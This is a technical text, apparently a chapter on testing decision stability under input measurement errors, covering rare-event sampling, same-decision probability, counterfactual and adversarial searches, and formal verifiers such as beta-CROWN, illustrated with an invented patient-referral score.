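To have a 95% chance of seeing a flip that occurs with probability p, a tester needs about 3/p draws, or about three million for a one-in-a-million flip. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, about four will flip per year. Whether such rare flips are worth looking for depends on how serious their consequences are.

Multilevel splitting finds rare flips by breaking one unlikely event into several likelier ones. To apply it to the invented patient, the tester draws 10,000 sets of errors and keeps the tenth with the lowest scores, those below about 0.58. The tester copies these at random until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score back above 0.58 or an input outside its bounds. This gives a new sample of errors that all bring the score below 0.58,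 and about 24% of them also bring it below 0.5. The flip probability is 0.1 × 0.24, or 2.4%, as before. For a rarer flip, the tester repeats the process with lower and lower levels and multiplies the shares that fall below each one. Six levels with a share of one tenth each give a probability of one in a million.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied splitting to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already defined 500 safety properties for the network and established that 172 of them could each be violated by some input. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172 and took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. It also worked on an image classifier with about two million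 parameters, where an estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because every small step requires another run of the model. The main settings in the collision test, 10,000 samples with 1,000 steps each, require ten million runs per level. Webb and colleagues found that using fewer samples and steps made little difference in that test. Even so, for a flip with a probability of 1 in 1,000, plain sampling is simpler and probably takes less computation.

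If no flip exists, the levels keep approaching the threshold without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen floor, and report the chance of a flip as zero. This does not prove that no flip exists, because, as they acknowledge, the method can miss flips confined to a region less likely than the floor.

The method also needs a graded output. A model that returns only "refer" or "don't refer" doesn't show which errors come closest to a flip. Tree ensembles do return a score, but it changes in jumps, which violates one of the assumptions needed for the splitting estimate to be unbiased. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) treats the problem as estimating the probability that a score passes a threshold, for both neural networks and random forests.

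Importance sampling is an older alternative, in which the tester draws from a distorted distribution where flips are common and weights each draw to correct for the distortion. It would suit the invented patient, whose flips all lie in one corner of the box. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers a harder case, a network that reads handwritten digits, with slight noise on each of an image's 784 pixels. The tester has to aim draws at the most likely errors that cause a misreading, and for this network those errors lie at a huge number of separate points.

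### Inputs that nobody has measured yet

Sometimes an input is missing altogether, and the person deciding can choose whether to obtain it. The same-decision probability, which Darwiche and Choi introduced in 2010, is the probability that the decision would stay the same if the missing values became known. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, define it for a decision d that is made when its probability reaches a threshold T:

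SDP = Σₕ [Pr(d | e, h) ≥ T] × Pr(h | e)

In this formula, e stands for the values already observed and h for one possible set of values for the missing inputs. The square bracket equals 1 if the decision stays the same with those values and 0 if not. The sum is therefore the total probability of the sets of values that leave the decision unchanged.

Their main example is a network of four sensors that detect intrusions. Before any reading, an intrusion has a probability of 50%. Sensors 1 and 2 are each right 55% of the time, sensor 3 is right 60% of the time and sensor 4 65%. The system raises an alarm if the probability of an intrusion is at least 55%. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are both positive. The probability is then 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or 60%, and the system raises the alarm. The other two sensors could still give any of four pairs of readings:

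| Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 | Chance of this pair | Probability of intrusion | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 29.0% | 80.6% | Yes |
| + | − | 23.0% | 54.7% | No |
| − | + | 24.0% | 64.9% | Yes |
| − | − | 24.0% | 34.9% | No |

The same-decision probability is 29.0% + 24.0%, or about 53%, so reading the other two sensors is almost as likely to cancel the alarm as to confirm it. If sensors 3 and 4 had been the positive ones, the probability of an intrusion would have been 74%, and two negative readings from the weaker sensors would have lowered it only to 65%. The same-decision probability would therefore have been 100%, and there would have been no reason to read the weaker sensors.

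A decision with a larger margin is not always more stable, although it was in that comparison. Chen and colleagues give two cases with other sensor accuracies and a threshold of 50%. In the first, the probability of an intrusion is 77.5% and the same-decision probability is 78%. In the second, the probability of an intrusion is only 59.9%, but the same-decision probability is 100% because the remaining sensors are too weak to change the decision.

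The same-decision probability can be sensitive to the threshold. In the table, one pair of readings gives 54.7%, just below the required 55%. Lowering the threshold to 54% would make that pair lead to an alarm too, raising the same-decision probability from 53% to 76%. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) studies how the measure responds to such changes. If the threshold is a rough choice, the tester should try nearby values.

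Chen and colleagues use the measure to decide when to stop gathering data and, if more is needed, what to gather next. They choose the input that most raises the expected same-decision probability, which may not be the one that most reduces uncertainty about the hypothesis. In their example, one sensor reduces that uncertainty almost twice as much as another (0.53 bits against 0.28), but reading it first raises the expected same-decision probability from 0.595 to only 0.805, while reading the other first raises it to 0.905. The more informative sensor sometimes gives a neutral reading, after which the decision is as likely as not to change.

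A drawback of using the measure as a stopping rule is that it ignores the stakes. Chen and colleagues describe two investment choices in which gathering more information raises the expected gain from $500,000 to $1.18 million. In one, the information would change the decision 40% of the time. In the other, it would do so only 1% of the time, but in those cases it would reveal an enormous profit. They suggest that a cautious investor might not gather the information in the second case. A doctor ruling out a rare but fatal disease also faces a small chance that a test would change the decision, but would usually want the test.

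The same idea applies to the invented score. Suppose nobody has measured the lactate and the system fills in 2.0. The score is then 0.52, and the rule refers the patient. The rule would still refer the patient at any true lactate of at least 1.975. If 60% of similar patients have a lactate that high, the same-decision probability is 60%, which is a strong reason to do the blood test before acting on the score.

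Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, class the same-decision probability as a way of explaining decisions, because it addresses whether there is enough evidence to decide. In their medical example, the model gives an 84.35% probability that a patient smokes. The same-decision probability, which is the chance that this conclusion would survive further information, is 83.88%. The two numbers are easy to confuse because they are so close.

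Computing the same-decision probability exactly is very hard. Each missing yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, and no known method avoids this growth in every case. The general problem is complete for the complexity class PP^PP, which is thought to be harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Chen and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes models, in which each input contributes independently to the score, as in the intrusion example. Their proof uses the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. In their model, each missing input adds or subtracts one of the numbers, so the same-decision probability falls below one half exactly when such a division exists.

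Many practical cases are easier. Chen and colleagues' algorithm fills in the missing inputs one at a time and checks whether the remaining ones could still change the decision. If they can't, it counts or discards all combinations of the remaining inputs at once. On a model with 30 missing inputs and 1.6 billion combinations, the algorithm took 15.5 seconds, while checking every combination did not finish within 20 minutes. The hardness results also concern exact answers. If the model runs quickly and the tester can draw plausible values for the missing inputs, sampling gives an estimate with the same confidence interval as any other flip test.

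### Flip tests and the model's own confidence

Most classifiers already give a confidence score, usually the highest probability they assign to any answer. A flip test requires many more runs of the model, so it should provide information that the confidence score doesn't. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether it does for image classifiers. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by 2° or blurring it slightly, and combined how often the answer stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

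They then tested how well each score separated correct answers from wrong ones, measured by the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing). On clean images, the consistency score did worse than plain confidence in every family of models. For standard image networks with only the last layer retrained, the consistency score reached 0.819 and plain confidence 0.876, though the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Averaging the model's probabilities over slightly altered copies of the image worked better than counting disagreements. On one group of models, averaging reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for plain confidence.

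Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. A perturbation can flip an answer only if the margin between the top two outputs is at most √2 times the distance the perturbation moves the outputs. The original output already gives the margin, so a flip test can add information only if perturbations move the outputs further for wrong answers than for correct ones with the same margin. On clean images, they hardly did. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement scored 0.515 at separating correct from wrong answers, which is close to guessing.

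Consistency did help when the confidence was misleading. On images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. When an attacker had altered images to cause wrong answers, consistency scored 0.83 at separating them from clean ones, against 0.37 for confidence, because the attack produces wrong answers with very high confidence. But a detector trained only on clean images gained just 0.009 on noisy ones, and an attacker who knew about the check could evade it, although such attacks rarely changed the model's answer.

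The same inequality gives a rule for screening new images without perturbing them. Kalita and Singh measured how far the six alterations moved the outputs on a separate set of images and used this to set a threshold. Any new image with a margin above the threshold counts as safe from flips. At the 5% level, the rule passed 23% of images, and the share of all images that passed and then flipped did not exceed 5% in any run. Because the 5% limit is a share of all images, more than one in five of those that passed could flip without breaking the guarantee, although almost none did.

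These results are evidence against using flip tests to find wrong answers on ordinary data. For the separate question of whether an input error could change a decision, the margin is a good first filter but not enough by itself. Kalita and Singh applied the same six alterations to every image, but patients with the same margin can have very different measurement errors. Suppose a second patient has the same four values as the invented one, but the lactate comes from a handheld meter and, after correction for bias, could still be wrong by up to 1.0 in either direction. The score is again 0.76 and the margin 0.26, so any confidence figure computed from the recorded values is the same for both patients. If the errors are uniformly distributed, the second patient's flip probability is 34%, compared with 2.4% for the first.

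## Searching for the nearest input that changes the decision

Random draws can easily miss a flip that takes up only a small corner of the perturbation set. A directed search looks for one on purpose, by solving this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d(x, x′) is a distance between the recorded inputs x and the altered inputs x′, and the solution is the nearest counterfactual. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) states the problem in this form and solves it for models made of many decision trees. If the nearest counterfactual lies within the error bounds, the decision is not worst-case stable, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the counterfactual.

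### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Two groups of researchers arrived at this problem separately. In computer security, x′ is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. In research on explaining decisions, x′ is a counterfactual explanation, used to tell a rejected applicant what would have had to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, introduced counterfactual explanations to machine learning and called an adversarial perturbation a counterfactual "by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the altered quantities mean to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial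 Examples*, worked out when popular methods from the two fields give the same answer, and how much their answers can differ when they don't.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples differ formally in two ways. An adversarial example must be misclassified, which requires a correct answer to compare with, whereas a counterfactual explanation only has to receive a different decision. A counterfactual explanation should also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be close without being the closest. In Freiesleben's loan example, the explanation is that the applicant would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer loan. The attack is to claim two more pets than the applicant has, because the bank will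 probably not check.

A stability test looks for plausible input errors that would change the decision, so it needs different constraints from an explanation method. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) distinguishes plausibility (whether x′ resembles real data) from actionability (whether the person could get from x to x′). Explanation methods usually forbid lowering an age because a person can't become younger. A stability test has to allow it because a self-reported age can be too high. It should also rule out the extra €5,000 if the bank has verified the salary. The error bounds replace the actionability constraints, but the test still needs some form of plausibility constraint.

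### How the distance changes the answer

For the invented patient, it makes sense to measure each change in units of its error bound, so that 1 means the whole bound. Age stays fixed, the full bounds on lactate, heart rate and pressure are worth 0.16, 0.08 and 0.15 points of the score, and the margin is 0.26. Three common distances give three different counterfactuals:

| What the search minimises | Lactate | Heart rate | Pressure | Changes in units of the bounds | Within the bounds? |
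|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest change (L∞) | 2.17 | 95.3 | 111.3 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | Yes |
| The Euclidean distance (L2) | 2.15 | 96.5 | 111.6 | 0.76, 0.38, 0.72 | Yes |
| The sum of the changes (L1) | 1.975 | 98 | 108 | 1.6, 0, 0 | No |

Minimising the sum puts the whole change on lactate because lactate lowers the score most per unit of bound. The resulting change is too large to be an analyser error. A tester who saw only this result might conclude that the decision was safe, although the first two rows show that the decision can change within the bounds. Minimising the sum while staying within the bounds moves lactate to 2.1 and pressure to 111.3.

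Choosing the distance that matches the perturbation set is safer. The box of error bounds is exactly the set of inputs within an L∞ distance (the largest change in any single input) of 1, and the ellipsoid is the set within a Euclidean distance of 1. The smallest L∞ distance to a flip is 0.67 (the info-gap result of two thirds) and the smallest Euclidean distance is 1.11, so the box contains a flip and the ellipsoid doesn't, as found earlier.

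The choice of distance can also reflect a belief about how errors are distributed. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people could use counterfactuals to check their own records for mistakes. They defend the L1 distance for this use because it fits independent errors that are usually tiny and occasionally large. If such errors follow a Laplace distribution scaled to each bound, the nearest input under L1 distance that changes the decision is also the most probable one. If the errors are normally distributed, the most probable one is the nearest under Euclidean distance.

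Scaling matters as much as the type of distance. With the Euclidean distance in raw units, the search lowers lactate by 0.32 and barely changes the other inputs, because 1 mmol/L counts the same as 1 mmHg. Wachter and colleagues found the same problem in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance-exam score of 39, the search with unscaled distance lowered the average to 1.5 and left the exam score almost unchanged. For another, it proposed an average of −1.6. When they instead divided each change by the feature's typical spread and summed the results, the search changed only the first student's exam score, to 34. Spread is a reasonable scale for an explanation, but a stability test should use the error bounds, for the reasons given earlier.

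How hard it is to change a model's decision can depend on which distance is used to measure changes to the input. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees (trees added one after another, each correcting the last) to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, and included millions of images with up to 28 of their 784 pixels altered. Changing the resulting model's decision required altering more pixels than for any other model they tested. But when measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance, the change required was smaller than for boosted trees trained without the altered images.

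### Linear scores

For a linear score, a formula gives the nearest flip. Let aᵢ = |wᵢ|eᵢ be the effect of moving input i by its full bound. The nearest distances are:

- L∞: margin / Σaᵢ = 0.26 / 0.39 = 0.67
- L2: margin / √(Σaᵢ²) = 0.26 / 0.233 = 1.11
- L1: margin / (largest aᵢ) = 0.26 / 0.16 = 1.6

Logistic regression works the same way, since any cut-off on its probability corresponds to a cut-off on its score.

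These formulas give inputs on the boundary, where the score is exactly 0.5 and the rule still refers the patient, so changing the decision requires a slightly larger change in the inputs. Rounding the inputs can also reverse the change in decision. The rounded values in the first row of the table give a score of 0.503, so the rule still refers the patient. With the same heart rate, a lactate of 2.16 and a pressure of 111.4 give 0.492, which does change the decision. The tester should rerun the model on the exact values that will go into the report.

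### Models with gradients

A neural network's score is not linear, but its developer can compute its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways to use it. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, moves every input by its full bound in the direction that pushes the score towards a different decision. For the invented score, this single step reaches the worst corner of the box, where the score is 0.37.

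In a neural network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so one long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each. If a step takes an input outside its bound, the method moves it back to the edge. This is the projection. With steps of a quarter of each bound, the invented score falls by 0.0975 per step, and the decision flips at the third step, with a score of 0.47. The projection would first be needed at the fifth step.

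This method searches for any flip within the bounds, which may not be the nearest. To find the nearest, the tester can repeat the search with smaller bounds. For the invented patient, the search finds a flip at three quarters of the original bounds but none at half, and further attempts converge on two thirds. Another method, DeepFool, searches for the nearest flip directly. It treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the Euclidean formula to move to the estimated boundary, and repeats from there.

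Wachter and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity to minimise. With z(x′) for the model's score and t for a target score on the other side of the threshold, it is:

λ(z(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a score far from the target, and the second penalises an x′ far from the original input. The search starts with a small λ, finds the best x′, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the invented patient, with a target of 0.45 and squared Euclidean distance in units of the bounds, the score falls only to 0.65 when λ is 10. When λ is 100, it falls to 0.498 and the decision flips. If the target is 0.5, the score approaches 0.5 from above as λ grows, and the decision never flips.

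Such a search can get stuck at a point where every small change gives a worse result, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 tabular data sets. No method was best on every measure. Wachter and colleagues' method and CADEX, another gradient method, gave the closest counterfactuals, though sometimes in regions with little real data. CADEX also failed fairly often to change the decision when the data included categories. Run times ranged from under a second to over 470 seconds. Closeness matters most for a stability test, which favours these two methods, but the comparison doesn't show whether any method found the nearest counterfactual. This could have been checked for the half of the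 classifiers that were logistic regressions, because the formula gives the true minimum for them.

### Models that only return answers

A tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs has to search by trial and error. The growing spheres method draws random points in a ball around the case. If any of them flips the decision, it shrinks the ball until none does. It then searches one thin shell after another, moving outwards, until a point flips the decision. Finally, it resets as many of that point's inputs as it can to their recorded values without undoing the flip.

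Random search over shells works well for the invented patient. The nearest point that flips the decision is 1.11 away, in units of the bounds, and about 3.6% of the points on a sphere of radius 1.2 flip it. With 50 inputs and a straight boundary at the same distance, fewer than one in 10²⁰ points on that sphere would flip it. A search with 1,000 draws per shell would then typically find its first flip at about twice the true distance, which might make a fragile decision look stable.

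Other methods start from an input that already gets the other decision and move it towards the recorded input without letting the decision change back. Two examples described by He and colleagues are Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which needs fewer model runs. A recorded patient who got the other decision is a good starting point, because the distance to that patient is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. A binary search along the line between the two patients lowers this limit with a handful of model runs.

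Genetic algorithms keep a population of altered inputs. In each round, they score every member on how close it comes to changing the decision, how far it is from the original input, and whether it breaks any rule about valid inputs. They then combine and randomly alter the best members to produce the next population. They need no gradient and can handle awkward rules, but they take many model runs and require choosing many settings.

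### Exact search in tree ensembles

A tree ensemble's score is constant between its thresholds and jumps at them, so its gradient can't guide a search. But an exact search is possible because the score changes only at the thresholds. Suppose three small trees vote on the invented patient. The first votes to refer if lactate is at least 2.2, the second if lactate is at least 2.0, and the third if pressure is below 111. All three vote to refer, so the decision changes only if at least two of them change their votes.

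These thresholds divide the inputs into six boxes (three ranges of lactate times two of pressure), and the decision is the same everywhere within a box. The search therefore only has to compare the nearest edges of the boxes that give the other decision. Moving lactate to just below 2.2 and pressure to 111 changes two votes, and the moves are 0.5 and 0.6 of their respective bounds. Moving lactate alone to just below 2.0 also changes two votes, but that is 1.5 bounds away. The combined change is the nearest counterfactual under all three distances in the table above.

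Listing every box soon becomes impossible. A hundred trees with five levels of splits can have 3,100 thresholds, and if these are spread evenly over ten inputs, they make about 10²⁵ boxes. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore translate the problem for an integer-programming solver. This is software that looks for the best combination of yes-or-no choices and discards whole groups of combinations once it can show that they contain nothing better. One variable per threshold records whether the altered input is below it, and one per leaf (an end point of a tree) records whether the tree ends there. The constraints are:

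- The threshold variables must be consistent. A lactate below 2.0 is also below 2.2.
- Each tree must end in exactly one leaf, and the altered input must meet all the conditions on the way to it.
- The values of the chosen leaves must add up to the other decision.

For L1, the distance is a weighted sum of the threshold variables, and the solver minimises it. The other distances need only small adjustments. Error bounds make the problem easier because they fix some variables in advance. For example, if lactate is between 2.1 and 2.5, it cannot be below 2.0, so the variable for that threshold is already fixed.

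Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that determining whether a tree ensemble gives a particular decision for at least one input is NP-complete, so no translation is likely to be fast for every model. In practice, solvers can handle many of the models people use. Parmentier and Vidal used far fewer yes-or-no variables, roughly one per level of each tree, and found nearest counterfactuals within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees.

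*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four exact approaches on ten tabular data sets, with 250 searches per data set and model. The paper's own approach, constraint programming, works directly with the intervals between thresholds and was the fastest overall. With 100 trees whose confidence scores are added up, its median time was 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the data set, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for Parmentier and Vidal's formulation. When each tree cast a single vote, an approach based on Boolean logic was usually the fastest.

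An exact search is worth a few seconds per case because it avoids the errors of inexact searches. Khouna and colleagues cite earlier results in which inexact searches returned changes more than ten times larger than necessary. If the true distance is 0.67 and the search reports 6.7, a decision that fails the test appears to pass by a wide margin.

An exact solver can also run out of time. For the specially trained boosted trees, Kantchelian and colleagues' solver had not finished after a day, so they reported the best flip it found within an hour. That result shows only that the nearest flip is no farther away than that one. If the solver finishes and the nearest flip is outside the bounds, it has proved that the decision is stable within them.

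### Categories and impossible inputs

Most models use one-hot encoding, which represents a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. A search that treats these entries as ordinary numbers produces values that match no category. In the law-school example, race was coded 0 or 1, and the first counterfactuals gave it values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the closer result. In a network-traffic test in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), HopSkipJump without constraints gave zero-or-one entries values as high as 247,739.

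Gradient searches can leave categorical inputs almost unchanged, which is easy to miss. A study by He and colleagues tested five gradient searches on neural networks. Four changed at most about 1% of the category entries, while the fifth, projected gradient descent, changed about half. The researchers credit its projection step, but its random starting point seems a likelier cause, because a very similar method without the random start left the categories unchanged. Even when a search does change an entry, moving it from 0 to 0.2 does not turn one category into another. If a gradient search finds no input that changes the decision, it has therefore probably not tested whether a wrong category code would.

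Usually only a few codes could be the true one for each categorical input, so the tester can run a separate search over the numeric inputs for every combination of codes. Three categorical inputs with two, three and four possible codes need 24 searches. Exact solvers don't need these separate searches, because they can encode each categorical input as a list of 0s and 1s and require exactly one entry to equal 1.

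Relations between inputs, such as between the mean and maximum of the same readings, are harder to respect. *TabularBench* (2024), a set of tests for neural networks on tabular data, reports that such relations can make ordinary gradient searches ineffective at producing valid inputs. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity the search maximises. It also recomputes, after every step, any input that the others determine.

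Explanation methods often also require the counterfactual to look typical. Parmentier and Vidal do this with an isolation forest, a set of random trees that isolates unusual records in fewer splits than ordinary ones. Khouna and colleagues found that between 18% and 96% of nearest counterfactuals passed such a check when the search did not include it. Requiring all of them to pass raised their method's median time to between 9 and 43 seconds.

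That requirement is too strict for a stability test because it excludes real people. Khouna and colleagues set the forest to flag 10% of the training records as outliers. Allowing only combinations of categories that occur in the training data is too strict for the same reason.

### When a search finds nothing

A directed search, like random sampling, can miss an input that changes the decision, so finding none does not prove that none exists.

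Simonetto and colleagues showed how misleading this can be. They tested five types of neural network on four tabular data sets and measured the share of records whose correct classification each search failed to change.

| Network and data | No search | Weaker search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, phishing websites | 93.6% | 91.9% (older gradient search) | 10.9% (improved gradient search) |
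| RLN, credit scoring | 68.3% | 68.3% (older gradient search) | 0.2% (improved gradient search) |
| TabNet, botnet traffic | 96.1% | 96.1% (improved gradient search) | 0.0% (genetic search) |

The older gradient search shortened its steps on a fixed schedule and started only from the recorded input. The improved search shortened its steps only when progress stalled, kept some of the direction of earlier steps, and also started from a random point. On the botnet data, the improved search found no input that changed a decision by any of the five networks. The genetic search then changed the decision on every record that TabNet had classified correctly.

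The length of the search also affected the results. The RLN network still classified 94% of the botnet records correctly after the standard genetic search. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 200, accuracy fell below 40%, and with 1,000 rounds it fell to zero. Two other networks stayed at 95.3% throughout. They may be stable within the limits of the test, or a search that nobody has tried on them might change their decisions.

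Silva and colleagues found a similar spread with a single boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions. On the same 1,000 records, four searches changed 0%, 9.4%, 42.9% and 89.2% of the decisions. ZOO changed none because it estimates slopes by changing each input slightly, which usually leaves a tree ensemble's output the same. A2PM, which is designed for tabular data, changed the most and took under a second, compared with several minutes for the two in between. It could change the network protocol and the state of the connection, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of measurement errors.

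Silva and colleagues' tool turns such results into a robustness score out of 100. The model scores 65 when the tool averages over all the searches and 13 when it uses only the most effective ones. Only the second score is relevant to a claim of stability, because a changed decision found by one search exists even if the others miss it. Adding a useless search would raise the average without making the model more stable.

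Several checks can reveal that a search is failing, though passing them all does not prove that it works. One is to run the search on a problem with a known answer. On the invented score, a search under the L∞ distance should return 0.67. Logistic regression also provides a test, because the formula gives the nearest input that changes the decision for any such model. The Carlini and Wagner attack, one of the methods that He and colleagues tested, changed no inputs at all for logistic regression on two data sets, possibly because they allowed it only ten steps per round.

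Another check is to widen the bounds. A larger perturbation set contains every flip in the smaller one, so the number of flips found can't fall if the search works properly. For one neural network on breast-cancer data, He and colleagues found that the number did fall at some larger bounds, and they suggest that the network's gradients may have led the search in the wrong direction. If the bounds are wide enough to include a real record with the other decision, there must be at least one flip to find, because that record is one. On the botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues found that allowing larger changes made little difference. The search may have missed flips, although the 360 rules for valid records in that data set may also have left few to find.

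An easier search should also never find fewer flips than a harder one. Silva and colleagues ran Boundary Attack once to reach any other class and once to reach one particular class. The second task is harder because every success at it also counts as a success at the first. But the first run changed 9.4% of the decisions and the second changed 10.9%, so the first must have missed some flips. Similarly, if random draws within the same bounds flip a decision and the directed search doesn't, something is wrong with the search.

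The tester should use several starting points and several kinds of search, and keep adding rounds until the number of flips levels off. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, only the improved gradient search could flip 477 of the records, and only the genetic search could flip another 953. They therefore run the fast gradient search first and use the genetic search on the records it didn't flip, which takes as little as a fifth of the time of the genetic search alone. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) adopted the same combination because it covered the other attacks then available. If no search finds a flip, the tester can report that these methods, with this many starts and model runs, found none within the stated bounds.

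## Proving that no flip exists within the bounds

When every search has failed to find a flip, the tester can try to prove that none exists. A program that attempts such a proof is a verifier. It takes the model, the recorded inputs and the error bounds, and it ends with one of three verdicts:

- Proved stable: no input in the perturbation set changes the decision.
- Flip found: the verifier returns an input within the bounds that changes the decision.
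- Undecided: the verifier ran out of time, or its calculation was too coarse to settle the matter.

For a linear score, adding up the largest fall that each input's error could cause shows whether a flip exists within the bounds. For the invented patient, the total is large enough to flip the decision. If the error bounds were half as large, the score could fall by at most 0.195, which is less than the margin, and this would prove that no flip exists.

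The lowest score of a neural network is much harder to calculate, so verifiers calculate a lower bound, a number that the lowest score cannot fall below. If the bound is above the threshold, the decision is stable. If it is below, either a flip exists or the bound is too low. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, call a verifier complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time, and incomplete if it may end undecided. Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never report a decision as stable when a flip exists.

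### A network small enough to verify by hand

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU neurons. ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input, recorded as 0 with an error bound of 1, and two such neurons:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The decision holds if y is above 0. One of the two neurons is always 0, so y equals 1.5 − |x|. Its lowest value within the bounds is 0.5, which means the decision is stable. Real networks can't be simplified this way, so a verifier has to prove stability by a general method.

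Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, calculates each neuron's range separately and then combines the ranges. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The verdict is "undecided" because the calculation allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no value of x can cause.

With linear bounds, the verifier keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above the line (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. So y is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves the decision stable.

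Splitting the range of x at 0 also works. When x is 0 or more, the second neuron is 0 and y = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. When x is 0 or less, the first neuron is 0 and y = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every possible x, so they prove that y is always at least 0.5.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. They first calculate a range, from l to u, for the value a entering each neuron. If l is at least 0, the neuron passes a on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, its output is always 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose range includes values on both sides of 0, has to be approximated, with one line above its output and one below. The upper line is u(a − l)/(u − l), which gives (x + 1)/2 for the first neuron above.

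CROWN works backward from the output, layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its bounding lines until only a linear function of the inputs is left. The lowest value of that function over a box is the same kind of sum as for the invented score. The method takes little computation and runs well on graphics processors.

Where a neuron raises the score, the verifier needs a line below it. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but some values of α give much better bounds than others. Another small network shows the effect:

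y = 0.7 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1), for x between −1 and 1

The true lowest value of y is 0.2, at x = 0.5. With α = 0 for the second neuron, the lower bound on y is −0.3, and with α = 1 it is −2.3. The best choice, α = 0.25, gives −0.05, which is still too low for a proof.

The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0, a step known as branching. In the left half, the first neuron is 0 and y is at least 0.7. In the right half, the first neuron equals x, and α = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.7 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.2. Since y stays above 0 in both halves, the decision is stable, and the verifier doesn't need to split the second neuron. If a half had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again. A network with n unstable neurons can need up to 2ⁿ pieces, but verifiers usually settle most of these pieces in groups, long before splitting every neuron.

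In a deeper network, a split restricts a neuron inside the network rather than an input, and plain CROWN cannot use that restriction. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, includes it by adding a second adjustable number, β. Suppose two inputs u and v are between −1 and 1, a split guarantees that u − v is at least 0, and the verifier needs a lower bound on 2u − v. Without the restriction, the bound is −3. If β is at least 0, subtracting β(u − v) never raises the expression, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on 2u − v. With β = 1, the result is u, and the bound improves to −1. Wang and colleagues report that their method made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than earlier versions that used a linear-programming solver for every piece. The verifier α,β-CROWN is based on this method.

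### Solvers and tree ensembles

A tester can also hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. For integer programming, each unstable neuron gets a variable b that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If a is the output of the first neuron in the first small network, the constraints are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ b, a ≤ x + 1 − b

The constraints force a = x when b = 1 and a = 0 when b = 0. The solver looks for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y at most 0. If it establishes that there is none, it has proved that no flip exists within the bounds. Such solvers begin by letting b take fractional values. The highest a that the constraints then allow is (x + 1)/2, which is the same line that the previous approach used.

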